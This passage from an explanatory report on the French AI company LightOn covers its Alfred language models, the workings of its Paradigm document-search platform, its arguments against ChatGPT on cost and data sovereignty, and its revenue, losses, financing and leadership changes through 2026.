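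The examples came from four public datasets and one private one. OpenAssistant's oasst1 contains conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Anthropic's hh-rlhf contains pairs of answers, with the one a person preferred marked in each pair. Dolly contains 15,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks, and Natural Instructions is a large set of language tasks with written instructions. LightOn added its private dataset, "momentum-internal", which contains prompts that its staff had rated "gold quality" during their daily work. The card doesn't include the size of this dataset or show which data LightOn used at each stage.

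LightOn acknowledged that Alfred tended to reply in Spanish to short English greetings such as "Hello", and sometimes put its answers in quotation marks or added an emotion in brackets, such as "[sadly]". The company blamed these faults on patterns in the public datasets.

### The October 2023 version

For Alfred-40B-1023, LightOn started again from Falcon-40B and used only supervised fine-tuning. LightOn's *Model Card for Alfred-40B-1023* reports training on 100 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of what TII had used to pretrain Falcon. Short tasks made up half the data, long tasks 45 per cent, and text from RefinedWeb 5 per cent. Of the four sources used in July, only oasst1 is among the public sources listed on Hugging Face. LightOn also wrote or generated examples to suit its clients' work.

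The main technical change was the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, which grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Falcon encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the network, some pairs quickly and others slowly. Beyond 2,048 tokens the slow pairs reach angles that the model never met in training. LightOn slowed the rotations by raising b, the constant that sets their speeds, to

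b′ = b × (s + 1)^(D/(D − 2)),

where s = 4 is the factor by which the context grows and D = 64 is the length of the vectors being rotated. The fastest pair keeps its speed, while the slowest turns exactly s + 1 = 5 times more slowly. At token 8,192 it has therefore turned only as far as it used to by token 1,638, well within the familiar range. LightOn combined this with a small rescaling borrowed from YaRN, an existing method. The company tested the combination against other methods on its own benchmark of four tasks, each at lengths of roughly 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. It came first, but so narrowly that LightOn said more research was needed to confirm the result.

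The longer context did little harm to performance on short tasks. LightOn compared the model with one it had trained similarly on 2,048-token texts. The long-context model did better on most categories of standard tests and worse only on reading comprehension. LightOn's employees ranked the two models' answers about equally, although the long-context model had rare failures that the other did not.

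LightOn's *Introducing Alfred-40B-1023* (2023) makes larger claims. It describes a model that produces fewer "hallucinations" (invented facts), answers "I don't know" when it has no definite answer, and is better at discussing documents. In a November interview listed in Journal du Net's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), Daudet also promoted the second version as an improvement. LightOn reported no measurement of hallucinations in the announcement or the model card.

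Customers did not necessarily use these open models. With the July release, LightOn said that it was still refining Alfred and that Paradigm users had "a more advanced model" than the public. In November it said again that the open version might differ from the one Paradigm users had. It did not specify the differences, so tests of the open models can only suggest how good the commercial ones were.

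### Comparisons with GPT models

LightOn did not compare Alfred with any GPT model in either announcement or either model card. In the Orange interview, Daudet distinguished LightOn from ChatGPT by privacy and price, not answer quality. In his 2022 article, he credited GPT-3 with starting the wave of new AI companies but did not claim that LightOn's models equalled it.

Almazrouei and colleagues did make such a claim for Falcon, reporting that Falcon-40B outperformed GPT-3. Their best evidence is an average over HellaSwag, LAMBADA, Winogrande, PIQA, ARC and OpenBookQA, with the same prompts and scoring for both models. They compared only the 180-billion-parameter Falcon with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but also gave scores for Falcon-40B on three of the same tests, under the same conditions.

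| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Falcon-40B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0 | 81.0 | 83.0 | – | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0 | 76.2 | 77.3 | – | – |
| HellaSwag (likely continuation of a scene) | 0 | 78.9 | 82.7 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | 10 | – | 85.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (what a word refers to) | 0 | 70.2 | 76.0 | – | – |
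| Winogrande | 5 | – | 81.8 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 5 | – | 57.0 | 70.0 | 86.5 |

Falcon-40B was level with GPT-3.5 on tests of everyday common sense but 13 points behind on exam questions, where guessing scores 25. It was well behind GPT-4 on all of these tests, none of which is in French.

The GPT-3 scores in the table come from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and small differences in method can greatly affect the comparison. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, Almazrouei and colleagues list Falcon-40B at 61.2 and GPT-3 at 57.6. But they included the possible answers in Falcon's prompt, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-3. Without those answers, Falcon-40B scored 48.0 at best. Its overall lead over GPT-3 still looks sound, because it also has the higher average when the prompts match.

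These results are now out of date. In late 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best models with freely downloadable parameters are Chinese and some months behind them.

There seems to be no published comparison of Alfred with a GPT model, and Falcon's scores can't stand in for Alfred's because fine-tuning changed them. According to the July card, RLHF made the model much worse at arithmetic and somewhat worse at answering questions. The model improved at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and stayed about the same at common sense and reading comprehension. LightOn argued that such tests are unfair to models trained with RLHF because the tests measure the probability a model gives to each of several fixed answers, and RLHF distorts those probabilities even when the model's written answers are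 good.

Almazrouei and colleagues found some support for this view. They fine-tuned several versions of Falcon-40B on different data and had 15 people rate the answers to 250 prompts without knowing which version had produced them. The version that scored best on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, was the one they liked least. Ratings of this kind would be the right test for Alfred. LightOn said in the July card that a human evaluation was under way, but the only human judgements in the October card are rankings of two versions of Alfred by LightOn's own employees.

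## Paradigm, the platform sold to companies and public bodies

Unlike Alfred, which LightOn gave away, Paradigm is a paid platform that lets employees ask a language model about their organisation's documents. LightOn presented it in June 2023 and has sold licences for it since 2024, according to LightOn's *FY 2025 Revenue up by 54%* (2026). Customers that chose it in 2025 include the aircraft engine maker Europrop International, the space instrument maker Sodern, the asset manager LBP AM, the hosting company Cyllene and Afnic, which runs the .fr internet domain. By June 2026 about fifteen French public institutions had LightOn's software, according to ABC Bourse's *LightOn déploie son IA souveraine dans une quinzaine d'institutions publiques* (2026).

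### From a question to an answer

An engineer might ask Paradigm how much notice the company must give to end a supply contract. Daudet's December 2025 slides name the parts of the platform that would handle this question. The steps below are the usual ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model then answers from them.

The engineer signs in with a company account, and the account's role determines which documents the search may cover. This restriction has to apply before the search because a language model may repeat anything in its prompt. The system can safely hide a confidential contract from the engineer only by keeping it out of the prompt.

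When someone adds a document, such as a contract, Paradigm's parsing software turns it into plain text, including any scanned pages and tables, and cuts the text into passages. Errors at this stage are hard to correct later. If the parser merges two columns of a table, a 30-day notice period may end up beside the wrong supplier, and the model will repeat the mistake.

To find the right passages, an encoder (a network that turns text into vectors) processes the question and every passage. In the simplest method, the question becomes one vector q and each passage one vector p, and the score of a passage is the product q · p, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A single vector has to summarise the whole passage, though, so a detail such as the supplier's name can get lost. "Late interaction" keeps a vector for every token and computes

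S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ).

For each token of the question, the software finds the best-matching token in the passage, then adds up the scores of these matches. This lets the supplier's name count separately, but a passage of 300 tokens needs 300 vectors instead of one. LightOn has built a model for each method, DenseOn and LateOn. Both are part of LightOn Console, a service for software developers that the company launched in June (LightOn, 2026).

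Paradigm then puts the highest-scoring passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer. The model needs no training on the contract, but the passages must fit into its context, which holds about 6,000 words in the second Alfred. Finally, an audit log records the exchange, so that a bank, for example, can later check how its staff used the system.

The platform can also carry out longer tasks. One workflow in Daudet's slides uses character recognition and runs Python code. In March 2026 LightOn added web search through a partner, Linkup. A web search has to send at least some words outside the customer's network.

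LightOn no longer emphasizes which language model writes the answers, and the model seems to have become replaceable. Daudet's slides offer a "State-of-the-art LLM, customized to your needs" without naming it, and the company's 2025 results do not name it either. LightOn's registration document lists the choice of models for its products, including open-source ones, among the risks to its business.

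### Smaller models for search and document reading

LightOn has moved its own model-building to the earlier steps. In December 2024 it released ModernBERT with Answer.AI, an American research company. Like CamemBERT, ModernBERT is an encoder that reads text in both directions, and it is useful for search and classification. Daudet's slides list it among LightOn's contributions to open-source large language models, although it does not generate text.

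The larger version has 395 million parameters and was a far smaller undertaking than Falcon. It went through about 2 trillion tokens, so the formula used above gives

6 × (395 × 10⁶) × (2 × 10¹²) = 4.7 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 55 PF-days, a fiftieth of the computing for Falcon-40B. A company with some fifty employees can afford work on this scale. Small models also suit customers who run everything on their own machines, because they leave more GPU memory for the language model.

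LightOnOCR-2, released in January 2026, does the parsing. It has about a billion parameters and converts an image of a page into text. LightOn told investors that the model's performance was "unmatched on the market" but gave no test scores in its financial releases. In June the company adapted it to Arabic with further training. LightOnOCR-3 followed on 8 October, according to the list of company announcements on the Euronext stock exchange.

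### Daudet's case against ChatGPT

When Orange asked what distinguished LightOn from ChatGPT, Daudet said that businesses using ChatGPT could not predict their monthly bill, while LightOn sold a software licence. He also said that competing tools did not give clients control over the security and governance of their data, which was critical in banking, insurance, technology and healthcare. Paradigm ran on the customer's own infrastructure, "unlike OpenAI which is a cloud-based solution".

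Daudet's point about cost was only partly true even in 2023. OpenAI charges by the token when a company connects its own software to a GPT model, so the bill rises with use and is hard to predict. But individuals could already subscribe to ChatGPT for a flat 20 dollars a month. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which it sells by the user, and it has since added usage credits for some features. A company can therefore budget fairly well for giving its staff ChatGPT, but it still faces the unpredictable costs Daudet described if it wants to process millions of documents automatically.

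The licence is also only part of the cost of Paradigm. A customer that runs it on-premises has to buy or rent GPUs and pay for them whether or not they are used. The bill is predictable, but it is lower than paying by the token only if the GPUs are busy much of the time. Daudet claimed that LightOn gave companies control over their costs, without claiming that it was cheaper.

His argument about privacy has held up better. OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data by default, and since 2025 it has let some of them store data in Europe. But their questions and documents still go to an American company, and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets the authorities order American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. That may be enough for a defence contractor to rule out OpenAI.

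On-premises installation is no longer a reason to choose LightOn over other suppliers. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also sell systems that run on a customer's premises. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download and run on their own machines, though they don't come with the access controls, search and logs of a platform.

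LightOn has also moved towards the cloud. By early 2026 it had a hybrid offer in which customers keep their data in-house but use GPUs that LightOn operates near Grenoble, in a data centre belonging to its French partner Oreus. LightOn says nothing is stored there, but the text must leave the customer's premises for the model to process it. LightOn Console runs as an online service, and LightOn Suite, a new platform announced on 13 October 2026, was available from its first day on the cloud of the French provider Scaleway. Daudet's contrast between an on-site product and a cloud product now applies to only part of what LightOn sells, and the rest differs from OpenAI's service because French companies run it.

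### The sovereign cloud

Daudet had set out his views on this subject in an article in November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was replying to Thomas Reynaud, head of Iliad, the French telecoms group that owns Scaleway, who had argued that Europe depended too heavily on American cloud companies. Daudet agreed and supported a "Buy European Act", but he thought a European cloud would be of little use without the right chips.

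He meant two generations of Nvidia GPUs, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had offered these high-end cards for two years, "an eternity" in his field, while European providers had none. The United States had just restricted their export to China, which he took as a sign of their strategic importance. He accepted that stocking mid-range machines made commercial sense for European providers, because 20 per cent of the range could meet 80 per cent of the demand. But he argued that a sovereign cloud built on that principle would shut out the most advanced AI.

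BLOOM's memory requirements support his point. The model takes up 350 gigabytes, so it would need at least 11 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each, like those LightOn used for PAGnol, and a large server usually holds only eight. Five A100s with 80 gigabytes each would be enough and would fit in one server. The French state had paid several million euros to train BLOOM, but French companies could not easily use it on a French cloud.

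Daudet said openly that LightOn was running its clients' models on an "extremely efficient" American cloud, but he did not name the provider. LightOn later also used Amazon's cloud service to train Alfred.

By October 2024, LightOn (2024) was promoting its software to investors as "souveraine" (sovereign), and by 2025 it called itself a pioneer of sovereign generative AI. Alfred's training does little to undermine this claim, because most of the training data was public and customers could run the finished model without Amazon. Hosting clients' models on an American cloud is harder to reconcile with it, because clients' text passed through machines under American control. Daudet criticised competitors for giving customers too little control over their data only months after LightOn had been relying on an American cloud itself. He had, however, publicly acknowledged using one, and moving the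 software onto customers' machines did address the problem.

The shortage he described has eased. Scaleway now has Nvidia's B300 chips, and the French start-up Arlequin AI plans to train its models on them, as Le Monde Informatique's *Arlequin AI mise sur les GPU B300 de Scaleway* (2026) reported in December. But these chips are American too. Software like Paradigm can keep data in France but cannot end its users' dependence on Nvidia, which in 2025 became LightOn's main explanation for its disappointing sales.

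### Sales, losses and financing

In November 2024, LightOn offered new shares at €10.35 each, aiming to raise about €10.4 million, or up to €13.5 million if demand was strong (LightOn, 2024). Trading began on 26 November on Euronext Growth, a Paris market for smaller companies. The figures below come from LightOn's *FY 2025 Results* (2026) and *Results for the six-month period ended 30 June 2025* (2025) and, for 2026, from ABC Bourse's *LightOn présente une hausse de son chiffre d'affaires au premier semestre 2026* (2026). Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the contracts in force at the end of the period.

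| | 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (€ million) | 1.13 | 0.71 | 1.74 | 1.07 |
| Operating loss (€ million) | 5.06 | 3.86 | 7.66 | 3.86 |
| Net loss (€ million) | 4.81 | 3.68 | 7.39 | 3.96 |
| ARR (€ million) | about 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Average number of staff | 34 | 50 | 52 | 58 |

Revenue grew by 54 per cent in 2025, but from a very low base. Revenue per employee was about €33,000, while the average employee cost €119,000. The operating loss understates what LightOn spent, because accounting rules let it treat €2.5 million of work on Paradigm as an investment. LightOn puts the 2025 loss at €9.1 million without that adjustment and before depreciation.

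Licences have replaced custom work as the main source of revenue. LightOn gives only growth rates for 2025, when Paradigm licence sales nearly tripled and services of the type it calls Forge declined. Quartr's *LightOn H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which software compiled from the company's documents, lists €849,000 from licences and €220,000 from related services for the first half of 2026. Calculated back from the growth rates, licence revenue was about €630,000 in the first half of 2025, nearly nine-tenths of the total, up from about €130,000, or roughly a fifth, a year earlier.

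Growth has since slowed. LightOn reported a 51 per cent rise in revenue for the first half of 2026, but the comparison is with a weak first half of 2025. Revenue rose only about 4 per cent from the second half of 2025, when it was €1.03 million, and ARR did not grow.

LightOn had aimed for €6 million of ARR by the end of 2025. On 15 October, when its latest figure was €1.51 million, it cut the target to between €3 million and €4 million. Even the lower end would have required it to double its ARR in three months, after adding €0.28 million in the previous three. Two months later, LightOn lowered the forecast again, to around €2 million. Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) H1 2025 earnings summary* also reports a revenue goal of €40 million for 2027, which is 23 times LightOn's 2025 revenue.

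In October 2025 the company blamed long sales cycles, with complex tenders and pilot phases. In December it added that high-end GPUs were scarce, so its core clients, organisations that wanted their own machines, were waiting for hardware and could not start their projects. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the on-premises model Daudet had promoted. Each customer had to find its own GPUs, whereas a cloud provider buys them and shares them among its customers.

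In the first half of 2026, new contracts only made up for those that customers had not renewed. The GPU shortage can't fully explain this, because customers with expiring Paradigm contracts had presumably already found the hardware to run it. LightOn does not say how many customers left or why.

LightOn's cash fell from €12.1 million at the end of 2024 to €3.9 million a year later, and operations used a further €5.1 million in the first half of 2026. On 13 April LightOn (2026) announced a bond financing of up to €4 million, led by the investment firm Vester Finance, and said its cash would last until the end of 2027. BFM Bourse's *LightOn accélère son activité, mais revoit ses perspectives de trésorerie* reported that in late July LightOn shortened this to the end of 2026. The company again cited the GPU shortage, along with clients' budget decisions and tensions in the Middle East. A post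 on a shareholders' forum, *LightOn : perspectives de trésorerie* (LV62870, 2026), put the fall in the share price on the day of the announcement at 24 per cent. At about €4, the shares had lost some 60 per cent of their value since the listing.

On 23 September 2026, LightOn arranged a second bond financing of up to €4 million with the same investors. Such deals dilute existing shareholders' stakes. In July alone, the company issued 87,746 new shares under the April bond, about 1.2 per cent of its capital (LightOn, *Information relative au nombre total de droits de vote et d'actions*, 2026). According to Quartr's summary, LightOn's assumption that it can stay in business depends on cost cuts, growth from its new products and a further €1.8 million of bonds. Some of its projected revenue was not yet under contract at the end of June.

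### The founders' departure from management

Daudet left his operational roles on 1 September 2025, before LightOn first cut its ARR target. In the announcement by LightOn (2025), he said the company needed "to adapt even more quickly" to provide a clear direction in a changing field. He said he was returning to "the academic world" and that his work at LightOn would focus on anticipating medium- and long-term disruptions. He did not mention the company's sales. He became president of a new Strategic Council, and LightOn's *Investors* page also lists him as a member of the audit committee and of the committee for nominations and pay.

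Carron resigned as chairman, chief executive and director on 9 July 2026, and the board split his role. Jean-Philippe Baert, who had spent more than 30 years in business software, including at Salesforce, became chief executive. Marie de Lauzon, an independent director since the listing, became chair. LightOn quoted de Lauzon as saying the priority was to "strengthen commercial execution" and turn the technology into recurring revenue. Daudet, Gigan and Krzakala remain on the board, but none of the four founders now runs the company. Baert reviewed the business over the summer and decided to focus its sales effort on search.
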